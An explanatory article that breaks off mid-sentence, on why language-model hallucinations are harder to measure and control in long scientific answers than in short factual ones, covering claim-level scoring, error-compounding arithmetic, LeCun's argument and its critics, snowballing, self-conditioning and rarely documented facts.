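# Why hallucination is harder to control in long scientific answers than in short factual ones

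## What short and long answers are, and how each is scored

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which words come next, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many of them can search the web before answering. A hallucination is a claim that a model states as fact but that is false or not supported by the relevant source. A true claim can therefore be a hallucination, as when a sentence about one drug cites a trial of another.

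Researchers use the word "hallucination" loosely. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in their titles from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought the field should separate hallucination from openly expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, define hallucination more narrowly, as text that departs from the model's training data or from its input. By this definition, a model that accurately repeats a mistake from its training data has not hallucinated. A reported hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the study counted.

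In short-form question answering, each question has one short answer, and a grader can mark the model's response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A long-form answer runs to a paragraph or more and makes many claims, and there is no single reference answer to compare it with.

### One subject asked both ways

The sky is blue because of Rayleigh scattering, the scattering of light by particles much smaller than its wavelength. A short-form question on the subject might be, "The strength of Rayleigh scattering is inversely proportional to which power of the wavelength?" The answer is the fourth, and a grader who has that reference answer can score a response without knowing any optics.

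A request to explain why the sky is blue, with sources, leaves the choice of content to the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) prints three answers that GPT-5 wrote to "Why is the sky blue?" at low, medium and high length settings. Only the medium answer includes the fourth-power law of scattering. The longest omits it but covers haze, polarisation and the butterscotch skies of Mars.

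Here is an invented answer to the same request, with one citation:

> Sunlight contains all the visible colours. Air molecules scatter short wavelengths more strongly than long ones, in inverse proportion to the fourth power of the wavelength. Lord Rayleigh traced this effect to the air molecules in 1871 (Strutt, 1871). The sky looks blue rather than violet because air scatters violet light less than blue and our eyes are less sensitive to violet. At sunset the light crosses more air, which removes most of the blue.

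Scoring a long answer involves breaking it into atomic claims, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information and can be checked separately.

| Atomic claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Sunlight contains all the visible colours | Supported |
| Air molecules scatter short wavelengths more strongly than long ones | Supported |
| The strength of the scattering is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the wavelength | Supported |
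| Rayleigh traced the effect to air molecules in 1871 | Not supported: the 1871 paper exists, but it credits small particles suspended in the air. Rayleigh made the case for molecules in 1899 |
| Air scatters violet light less than blue | False: it scatters violet more |
| Human eyes are less sensitive to violet than to blue | Supported |
| Sunlight crosses more air at sunset | Supported |
| The longer path removes most of the blue | Supported |

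Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are supported, which here is six out of eight, or 75%. Factual recall is the share of the facts an answer should contain that it includes. This answer omits that the Sun emits less violet than blue and that the upper atmosphere absorbs some of the violet, so its recall is incomplete under any reasonable list of expected facts.

The claim about 1871 is a content-grounding failure because the cited work does not support it. Citing a paper that does not exist, or naming the wrong author for a real one, would be a reference failure. Saying that scattering turns the daytime sky blue on every planet with an atmosphere would be an overclaim, a statement broader or more certain than the evidence allows.

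Abstention is also harder to see in a long answer. The model can answer the short question with "I don't know", which the marker sees. In the long answer it can leave out the sentence about 1871 because the date or the attribution is uncertain, and no reader would notice. Removing that claim and the false one about violet would raise precision to 100%, while the number of supported claims would stay at six.

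### Marking short answers: SimpleQA

The standard short-form test is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions from OpenAI that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. People wrote each question to have a single, indisputable answer that will not change over time. A second person then answered it independently, and the question stayed in the set only if the two answers matched. To keep the questions hard, the writers also looked at four attempts at each one by OpenAI models, nearly all of them versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one attempt was wrong.

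A language model grades each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. One example question in the paper asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. An answer that names Weghorst and adds the minutes of the goals is correct, but one that names him and adds that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect, because a contradiction counts even when it is hedged. Saying "I don't know" or advising the user to look it up online is graded "not attempted". The authors read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the grader on two. They estimated the error rate of the questions themselves at about 3%.

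SimpleQA combines the grades into an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The F-score is low if either share is low. In the original tests, GPT-4o got 38.2% right and declined 1.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and declined 35.0%. Their F-scores were close, at 38.4 and 35.0. Wei and colleagues point out that this score has a loophole, because a weak model gains by guessing whenever it is at least half sure. Their alternative gives one point for a right answer, none for declining and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of nine points, a model scores above zero only if it is right on more than nine in ten of the questions it attempts.

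The paper leaves open whether skill at short answers carries over to long ones full of facts.

### Marking long answers claim by claim

Nobody can list in advance every true claim a long answer might contain, so scoring has to start from the answer itself. Two works established this approach. In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which measures the factual precision of biographies. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced LongFact, a set of prompts for long answers on many topics, and SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which checks such answers against Google Search. Automatic checkers like SAFE are programs, usually built on a language model, that extract claims and check them against evidence they retrieve. Most later checkers follow the same steps.

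1. The checker extracts the atomic claims from the answer.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it stands alone, replacing pronouns and incomplete names. "This removes most of the blue" becomes "The longer path of sunlight through the air at sunset removes most of its blue light."
3. It retrieves evidence. In SAFE, as Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) explain in *HALLUHARD*, a language model writes a search query for the claim, receives short snippets of web pages, and writes the next query in the light of what has come back. It does this five times.
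4. It judges whether the evidence supports the claim. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, give the usual rule: one passage that supports the claim beyond debate is enough, and a claim without such a passage is not supported.
5. It adds up the verdicts.

Step 4 applies the label "not supported" both to the claim about violet light, which the evidence contradicts, and to a true claim for which the search found nothing. Some checkers separate these cases. The one that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use estimates the probability that each claim is true, given everything it retrieved, and labels the claim unverified if that probability remains at one half.

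Precision alone would be easy to game, because a model that wrote one safe sentence would score 100%. Long-form scoring therefore needs a stand-in for recall, and the usual one is a target number K of supported claims. Let S be the number of supported claims and N the number of all claims. Then:

P = S/N, R = min(S/K, 1), F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

P is precision and R is recall up to K, so R stops rising once the answer contains K supported claims. The score is zero if S, the number of supported claims, is zero. Like SimpleQA's F-score, it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but it is calculated over the claims in one answer instead of a fixed list of questions.

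The choice of K strongly affects the score. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the answers. HalluLens uses 32. *FactAlign* (2024), which trains models to be more factual in long answers, uses 100 and, like SAFE, adds to every prompt a request for as many details and examples as possible. The answer about the sky, with S = 6 and N = 8, scores 0.75 when K is 8, 0.30 when K is 32 and 0.11 when K is 100. A high K therefore favours longer answers.

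In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues gave the same models short and long questions, all drawn from Wikipedia. GPT-4o answered 52.6% of the short questions correctly, and 71.0% of the claims in its long answers were supported. These figures don't show that long answers are easier, because a short question fixes which fact the model must produce, whereas in a long answer the model picks its own facts and can stay with familiar ones. Refusal rates differed much more between the formats. Llama 3.1 405B declined 57% of the short questions and 9% of the long ones, and Claude 3 Sonnet declined 57% and 7%. The short and long prompts covered different material, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of length or of a claim's position in the answer. It does suggest that models which readily decline narrow questions seldom decline broad ones.

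### The puzzle in numbers

With web search, models can answer nearly all short factual questions correctly. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA. About 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty, so scores can't go much higher.

Long answers can also have low error rates without search. OpenAI reports that the three sizes of GPT-5 got between 0.7% and 2.8% of claims wrong on LongFact prompts, with about 1% for the full-sized model, and between 2.8% and 7.3% on FActScore's biographies. Its earlier model o3 got 5.2% and 6.8% of claims wrong on the two halves of LongFact and 23.5% on the biographies. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) summarizes the improvement as about six times fewer hallucinations.

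In tests from early 2026, Fan and colleagues checked the claims that models made in cited answers to research questions. With web search on, 29.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims failed, as did 52.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's.

So one long answer may contain 1% bad claims and another 50%, and length alone cannot explain the difference. The two tests also used different questions and scoring. OpenAI counted false claims on topics that the web covers well. Fan and colleagues counted a claim as hallucinated if the work it cited did not exist or did not support it, so a true claim with the wrong citation counted as hallucinated. They also drew half of their research questions from little-cited papers and ran each conversation for three turns. Neither test varied the length of an answer while holding everything else fixed.

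Models still get many short questions wrong when they can't use a search tool. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses a cleaned set of 1,000 questions to test what a model has stored in training. The best F-score it reports is 55.6, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is a harder and more recent test. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, which models answer without tools. The firm removed questions that models had come to find easy, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as it stood in autumn 2026, the most accurate model was Claude Fable 5.1, which answered 68% of the questions correctly.

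The same page lists a "hallucination rate" of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. These are not shares of all answers. The firm takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and works out how many of them it answered wrongly:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. It does not measure how much the model knows. On the original SimpleQA results, GPT-4o, which almost never declined to answer, would have a rate of 98%, compared with 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 21% for Claude 3 Haiku. Haiku's rate is by far the lowest of the three, but it answered only 5.1% of the questions correctly.

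### The competing explanations

The simplest explanation is that a long answer makes more claims, each of which could be wrong. Another is error propagation, in which an earlier mistake makes later ones more likely. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) reports runs of consecutive wrong answers that look like error propagation. A third is facts exhaustion, in which the model uses up what it knows reliably about a subject and goes on to less certain details. Both would make the end of an answer worse than its beginning. Developers' training and scoring methods may also reward saying more, so that models add claims they should have left out. Finally, part of the gap may come from the measurement, if automatic checkers reject true claims because the evidence is deep in a paper that they never open.

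## The view that more claims mean more chances to be wrong

A long answer can be less reliable than a short one even when the model is equally accurate on every claim. Suppose that a model gets 2% of its claims wrong, regardless of their subject or position in the answer. That rate is realistic for easy facts, and is close to that of GPT-5-thinking with search on SimpleQA once the faulty questions are excluded. The model will make 0.4 errors on average whether it answers twenty short questions or writes one explanation containing twenty claims. Someone who asks the short questions will think of it as 98% accurate, while someone who asks for the explanation will get a single document with a one-in-three chance of containing a mistake.

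### The arithmetic of independent errors

Let n be the number of claims in an answer and p the probability that any one of them is false. The expected number of false claims is the sum of the n separate probabilities:

expected errors = p + p + ... + p = np

This sum is the same whether or not the errors have anything to do with each other. The probability that the whole answer is free of errors needs a further assumption, independence: a mistake in one claim makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The probabilities that the claims are correct then multiply:

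P(no errors) = (1 − p)^n

If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that an answer is entirely correct is 98% with one claim, about 67% with 20 claims, and about 13% with 100. An answer with 35 or more claims is more likely than not to contain an error.

By the same formula, p must be about 0.26% for a 20-claim answer to be entirely correct 95% of the time, and about 0.05%, or one false claim in 2,000, for a 100-claim answer. As a rule of thumb, a model that writes twenty times as many claims needs an error rate twenty times lower to have the same chance of an entirely correct answer. An error rate that users would hardly notice in short answers can therefore put at least one false claim in most long ones.

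### When errors cluster

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that confuses two proteins with similar names may get several claims about them wrong, and a model that knows a subject well may get none wrong. Suppose that half of all 20-claim answers have no errors and the other half have an error rate of 4% per claim. The mean error rate is still 2%. In the second half, 44% of answers have no errors (0.96^20), so about 72% of all answers have none, which is the average of 100% and 44%.

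| Claims in the answer | Expected errors | Wholly right, independent errors | Wholly right, clustered errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 98% | 98% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 67% | 72% |
| 50 | 1 | 36% | 56% |
| 100 | 2 | 13% | 51% |

Clustering doesn't change the expected number of errors, but it concentrates them among fewer readers. If errors are independent, 33% of people who read a 20-claim answer see at least one false claim, and those people see 1.2 on average. In the clustered case, 28% see at least one, and they see 1.4 on average.

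If 2% of claims are wrong and no 20-claim answer contains more than one error, 40% of answers contain an error and 60% are perfect. If the same 2% error rate comes from answers in which every claim is wrong, 98% of answers are perfect, whatever their length. The mean error rate is therefore a poor guide to how many long answers are free of errors.

Clustering also makes spot checks more useful. If errors are independent, a reader who finds one false claim learns nothing about the others. In the clustered example, a reader who finds one false claim knows that the answer belongs to the bad half, and the chance that any other claim is false doubles from 2% to 4%. Finding ten correct claims in a row instead lowers that chance only slightly, from 2% to 1.6%.

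### LeCun's argument about tokens

Yann LeCun (2024), then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula to reach a much stronger conclusion in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard. He applied it to tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model writes one at a time. All the texts that a model could write form a branching tree, and the correct answers occupy a small part of it. Each new token has some probability e of taking the text out of that part. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed", that nobody can make them factual, and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

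LeCun described the redesign in an interview the same month, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. The system would first search for a good answer in abstract form and then put it into words. He called independence of errors "a very strong assumption" but still held that the drift is exponential. By the time of his September 2025 seminar at New York University, the slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", as the marketing news site PPC Land reported.

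Fridman asked whether a text that starts to go wrong might return to the truth, since the truth is well represented in the training data. LeCun answered that developers can train a model to respond well to perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that the remaining prompts are too varied to cover. This reply is hard to reconcile with the formula, which treats e as constant. If a model is reliable on familiar questions and unreliable on rare ones, e varies and errors cluster by question, much as in the example above.

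The argument also doesn't specify the per-token error rate e, on which its practical conclusion depends. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives the usual illustration, in which a 1% error rate per token makes the chance of at least one error within 200 tokens over 86%. At that rate, nearly every full-page answer would contain an error. But if a claim takes about 20 tokens, OpenAI's figure of roughly 1% false claims for GPT-5 on LongFact prompts implies an e of only 0.05%. This rate would still limit long reports, but the chance of a wholly correct answer would not fall to one half until about 1,400 tokens, or some 1,000 words.

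### Replies to LeCun

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a text never recovers from an error. Published replies dispute all three.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the constant rate. They divide tokens into a few "key" ones, such as those that settle a factual claim or a logical step, and a majority that grammar and the preceding text largely determine. With k key tokens among n, the formula becomes:

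P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

The error rate for the other tokens, e_non, is close to zero once the model has enough context. Arbuzov and colleagues use an estimate from earlier work that about 9% of tokens are key. If those tokens have a 1% error rate and the rest have none, a 1,000-token answer is correct about 40% of the time. If every token had a 1% error rate, the answer would be correct 0.004% of the time.

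Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest that k grows more slowly than n. If k grows with the logarithm of n, the chance of a correct text falls as a power of its length instead of exponentially, and if k stops growing, the chance levels off. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Some of their own evidence also conflicts with the suggestion, since a stable 9% share means that k grows in proportion to n, and the chance then still falls exponentially, only more slowly.

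Whether k levels off probably depends on the kind of text. A long proof or story may depend on a limited number of decisions, but a review of the evidence on a drug adds new doses, trials and effect sizes in every paragraph, any of which could be wrong. For such a review, the two-rate formula comes close to the simple view's (1 − p)^n, where n is the number of claims.

Arbuzov and colleagues also dispute that errors are independent. Most errors, such as an odd synonym, do no harm, but an error on a key token can put the answer on a wrong path that the later text follows fluently, so errors cluster. They add that gaps in knowledge produce the same mistake each time a model answers, while mistakes in reasoning vary between attempts.

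A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, whom Arbuzov and colleagues identify as the writer Gwern, rejected the assumption that errors are irreversible. The commenter argued that a model reasoning step by step can write down a wrong answer, then detect and correct the mistake, so the probability of error rises and then falls instead of simply accumulating with length. A defender of LeCun conceded this about factual errors but maintained that generated text still becomes exponentially less probable as a sample of human writing. The post's author replied that improbable text can still be coherent and true.

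In Bachmann and Nagarajan's version of the argument, errors accumulate only when the model uses its own output as input, so the model may still have learned to predict each token very well. A separate program that checks each step and backtracks could then recover a correct answer. Their version also assumes a single correct response, which suits a path through a maze better than an explanation that could take many correct forms.

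Miranda proposes modeling recovery with two states, on track and off track. If a text goes off track with probability e at each step and gets back on with probability r, the chance that it is on track settles at r/(r + e) after many steps. With e = 1% and r = 10%, that chance is about 91%, and it stays there as the text gets longer. Miranda also proposes comparing this model with LeCun's on real systems, but reports no results.

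Recovery helps most when only the end product counts, as with a proof or a program. In a long explanation, a false sentence in the second paragraph remains false even if the tenth paragraph is correct. Correction helps there if it happens before the reader sees the text. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, which covers their testing and safety, OpenAI (2025) writes that the models reason at length before they respond and that training teaches them to recognize their mistakes. Such checking lowers p, but the remaining errors still add up in the same way over the claims in the final answer.

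Theoretical work has also weakened the idea that next-token prediction has a built-in flaw. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) attributes the growth of errors seen in practice to imperfect learning, for example from the model's design or training data, rather than to a fundamental limit. The problem is harder when no setting of the model can reproduce the true distribution of text exactly. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), a learner could in principle avoid the growth of error with length even then, but efficient algorithms can reduce it only to a limited extent. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) finds that, in this harder case, standard training can amplify error even without any mismatch between the text a model trains on and the text it generates. All three papers measure how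 closely a model matches a distribution of sequences, which is different from factual accuracy, because a model that matched human writing perfectly would still repeat the false claims people write.

### More answers, more errors: OpenAI's o3

OpenAI gave a well-known statement of the simple view in the o3 system card, where it observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" than its predecessor o1, and so makes more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones. The evidence comes from SimpleQA and from PersonQA, a set of questions about people.

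| | o1 correct | o1 wrong | o3 correct | o3 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 47% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| PersonQA | 47% | 16% | 59% | 33% |

These are short questions, so "more claims" here means more questions attempted, and the test did not measure the length of an answer or a claim's position in it. If the percentages are shares of all questions, as their sums suggest, o1 attempted 63% of PersonQA and o3 attempted 92%. The share of attempts that were wrong also rose, from about 25% to 36%. If o3 had kept o1's error rate per attempt, it would have got about 23% of all questions wrong. The extra attempts account for roughly 7 of the 17 percentage points by which wrong answers rose, and the higher error rate accounts for the other 10.

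One possible reason is that o1 declined the questions it was least likely to get right, while o3 answered them. For every 100 PersonQA questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, giving 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. A model that attempts harder questions could get a larger share of its claims wrong without becoming worse at any particular question. OpenAI wrote that more research was needed to understand the cause.

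### Which unit matters to a reader

Developers now report errors both per claim and per answer. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it explained that error rates are far lower per claim than per answer because most answers contain many claims. The most detailed comparison covers earlier models answering prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, with web browsing on. The first three columns of figures below come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the GPT-5 system card, and the last is calculated from them.

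| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Implied false claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

The o3 model has a marginally lower error rate per claim than GPT-4o, but it makes about one more claim per answer, and slightly more of its answers contain a major error. This fits the view that more claims mean more chances to be wrong, although the differences are small and the two models differ in more than the number of claims they make. The large improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking came from a lower error rate per claim, which fell by about two thirds while the number of correct claims hardly changed.

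The two percentages are not directly comparable because, as OpenAI explains, the rate per claim includes minor errors, while the rate per answer counts only answers with at least one major error. If errors were independent and every answer had the average number of claims, about 70% of o3's answers would contain some error. Only 22% contained a major one. Minor errors could explain the gap, as could errors being concentrated in some answers, but the published figures aren't detailed enough to tell which. The automatic grader adds more uncertainty, since human reviewers agreed with it on 75% of the claims they checked.

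The figure a reader needs depends on how they use the answer. Someone who takes a single melting point from a reply of a hundred claims faces a risk of p, the chance that any one claim is false, and the other ninety-nine claims don't matter. An author who pastes the whole reply into a review article is responsible for all of it and should care about the number of errors. Checking ten randomly chosen claims gives that author little protection, because at p = 2% the sample has only an 18% chance of including a false one.

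Many readers want a conclusion, and the false claims that matter most to them are the ones it depends on. In the invented answer about the sky, the wrong attribution to Rayleigh's 1871 paper doesn't affect the explanation, but the false claim about violet light would misinform a reader who wanted to know why the sky isn't violet. Factual precision gives both errors the same weight.

If a conclusion depends on three claims, each with a 2% error rate, all three will be correct 94% of the time, however many other claims the answer contains. Extra claims can even make a conclusion more reliable. If either of two independent chains of three claims would be enough to support it, at least one chain will be entirely correct more than 99% of the time. An answer that cites two separate trials will contain more errors on average than an answer that cites one, but its conclusion may be better supported.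 The benefit disappears if both chains rely on the same mistaken fact.

OpenAI's division of errors into major and minor is a rough attempt to weigh them by importance. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error in an earlier model's answer. It reports whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. The second measure is closer to what matters to readers, because a user cared enough about that error to report it. But this measure misses errors that users didn't notice, which may be the majority in a long scientific answer.

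### What the number of claims cannot explain

On the simple view, each of an answer's n claims has the same probability p of being false, so the expected share of false claims is np/n = p, regardless of length. A 100-claim answer should contain five times as many errors as a 20-claim answer, but the same proportion of its claims should be false.

The number of claims can't explain why error rates are low on LongFact prompts and high in Fan and colleagues' research conversations, because both rates are already per claim. It also can't explain why factual precision falls as answers get longer in experiments that vary length. Precision falls only if the claims a model adds to a longer answer are less accurate, on average, than the ones it would have made anyway.

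## The views that mistakes spread and that reliable knowledge runs out

Two of the competing explanations could explain why later claims in a long answer are less accurate than the first ones: error propagation, in which early mistakes lead to more mistakes, and facts exhaustion, in which the model runs out of reliable knowledge. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets out both hypotheses and tests them on GPT-4o. The difference matters in practice because catching the first mistake should protect the rest of the answer if mistakes spread, but does little good if knowledge runs out. In that case, the model must either be given new information or be allowed to stop.

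### How a mistake becomes evidence

A language model predicts each word from text that includes its own earlier sentences, and nothing in those sentences marks which were well founded and which were guesses. If an answer begins by saying that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, the model may well go on to explain why the sky is paler inland, because that is a plausible continuation of the text. It would probably not have made this second claim after a correct opening.

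Training may make this worse. A model learns by predicting the next word of text that people wrote, but when it answers a question it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes the effect in terms of learned associations between sequences of words, where a false premise or several repetitions of a wrong answer strengthens the association with a false continuation.

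### Snowballing

In the best-known demonstration, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. A third asked whether a number was prime, a third whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and a third whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. ChatGPT was wrong on 60% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83%, with a justification every time.

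Zhang and colleagues then took the false claim out of each justification and asked the same model about it in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. For example, GPT-4 had said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745 (which is 9685), but when asked separately, it said that 13 is not a factor. They call it "snowballing" when a model supports an earlier error with false claims that it can reject when asked about them separately. The rates varied widely between tasks, with ChatGPT rejecting 97% of its invented flight connections but only 37% of its false factorizations. The figures may be somewhat inflated, because every claim tested was false, so a model that tends to answer "no" would score well.

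The models made their opening mistakes because each question takes several steps of reasoning, and a model that starts with "Yes" or "No" has to answer before it has taken any. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step", error rates fell to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4, although most of GPT-4's remaining mistakes still included a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately. Reasoning models now work through a problem before answering, so they less often have to commit to an answer early. Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing in open-ended writing too, where no prompt can anticipate the first mistake, but they did not test that. They also did not measure the length of answers or the position of claims within them.

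### Self-conditioning

In snowballing, the later error supports the earlier one. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether mistakes also lead to later mistakes that don't support them. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn of a conversation, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

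Accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones or with errors at a chosen rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was entirely correct, smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, which suggests that the length of the preceding text itself reduces accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But the more errors the history contained, the worse the models did, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a system trained to produce the most likely continuation will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

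Qwen3 models that reason before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training by trial and error may have taught these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text, or the models may have worked out each turn from scratch, since their reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. Removing older turns from the conversation helped other models. Prompting models to recheck their previous totals gave mixed results, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking.

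This is the strongest causal evidence for the general idea, because the researchers changed only the errors in the history. Its relevance to scientific answers is less certain, because the experiment measured position in a conversation rather than within one answer, and the models were given every fact they needed. Fan and colleagues nevertheless use self-conditioning to explain why models in their cited conversations did worse in later turns.

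### A wrong acronym in a scientific answer

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a hallucination spreading through an answer. An AI system answering questions about research papers expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" and went on to discuss the wrong physics. BVI stands for blade-vortex interaction, which causes a helicopter's slapping sound when its rotor blades pass close to the swirling air left by other blades. This noise involves dipole terms, which represent the sound of fluctuating forces on the blade's surface, but the system described monopole terms, which represent the sound of air that a moving blade pushes aside. Martin-Boyle and colleagues add that such explanations are internally consistent and may look credible to non-experts.

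The example is persuasive, but it doesn't establish that the wrong expansion caused the errors in the physics. A model that knows little about rotor noise might have confused the two kinds of term even with the right expansion. To find out, someone would have to supply the correct name, run the question again and see whether the physics improved. The system was also modest by current standards. The team used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023 that could run on local computers, and gave it up to 60 sentences retrieved from the papers.

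The study is unusual because scientists judged answers about their own papers. The research team included three scientists with 15 to 40 years of experience. Two of them wrote 68 questions about their own papers, in aeroacoustics and non-destructive testing, and commented on every answer. The team sorted the faults into 20 error patterns in seven categories. Ten more scientists, recruited at NASA's Langley Research Center, then each tested the system on three of their own papers.

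| Category | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | Giving differences of up to 16% where the source has 1% to 14% |
| Hallucination | Referring to page 13 of a ten-page article |
| Incomplete answer | Listing four microphone measurements without the conditions that give them meaning |
| Question interpretation | Describing what diffractive optics do when asked how they are made |
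| Synthesis | Discussing papers one by one when asked to trace a topic across them |
| Formatting | Adding justifications and impact when asked only for the main proposal |
| System failure | Calling a microphone design unstated when it was the subject of the paper |

The ten scientists first commented freely, then went through a checklist based on the schema. In their free comments, only one noticed invented citation details, because the system had got that scientist's own name wrong. With the checklist, eight found such errors. If authors miss fabrications in answers about their own papers, other readers are unlikely to catch a mistake before the rest of an answer builds on it.

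The schema has no category for a mistake that causes another, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not measure how long the answers were or where in them the errors occurred. The BVI case is therefore an example of mistakes spreading in science, but it doesn't show how common this is.

### How reliable knowledge runs out

A short answer can keep to facts that thousands of texts repeat. Any account of why the sky is blue can include the fourth-power law, which is in the standard textbooks. Far fewer texts mention when Rayleigh first credited air molecules with the effect, one of the points the invented answer about the sky got wrong. A model that has to fill five pages on the subject needs many of these less common details.

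A small calculation shows how this lowers precision. Suppose that a model has ten facts about a subject that it gets right 99% of the time, ten more that it gets right 95% of the time, and another twenty at 85%. If it uses them in that order, its answers have these properties:

| Claims in the answer | Factual precision | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.1 |
| 20 | 97% | 0.6 |
| 40 | 91% | 3.6 |

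Doubling the answer from 20 to 40 claims multiplies the expected number of errors by six, even though no mistake has caused another. Precision across the whole answer also understates the risk in the added claims, 15% of which are false.

The explanation assumes that models are less reliable on rarely documented facts, that they tend to state familiar facts first, and that they keep writing after their reliable knowledge runs out.

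### Evidence on rarely documented facts

Long answers about obscure subjects have been inaccurate since researchers first checked them claim by claim. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, and human annotators checked every claim against Wikipedia. *FActScore* reports that ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% for the best-documented people to 16% for the most obscure. PerplexityAI, which used a search engine, still lost half of its precision between the same two groups, whereas earlier work on short questions had found that retrieval kept accuracy steady as subjects became rarer.

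These systems are now long out of date, but later models show the same pattern. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which is mainly about reducing copyright risk, reports that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had substantially lower precision on the same kind of biography for rare and very rare people. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests memory with rarely documented facts because the leading models increasingly agree on the common ones.

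This evidence about obscure subjects supports facts exhaustion only indirectly, because facts exhaustion concerns obscure facts about any subject, even a famous one. The inference is still plausible. Wikipedia has a long article on penicillin, but the dose used in a particular early trial may be as poorly documented as a minor politician's career.

Recent models may also have trouble retrieving rare facts that they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model, given the original passage up to the missing detail, supplied that detail in most of its attempts. They counted it as *known* if the model usually answered correctly on each of four ordinary questions about it. These questions varied in wording and in direction. For example, "Where did Oasis play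 its first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" ask about the same fact in opposite directions.

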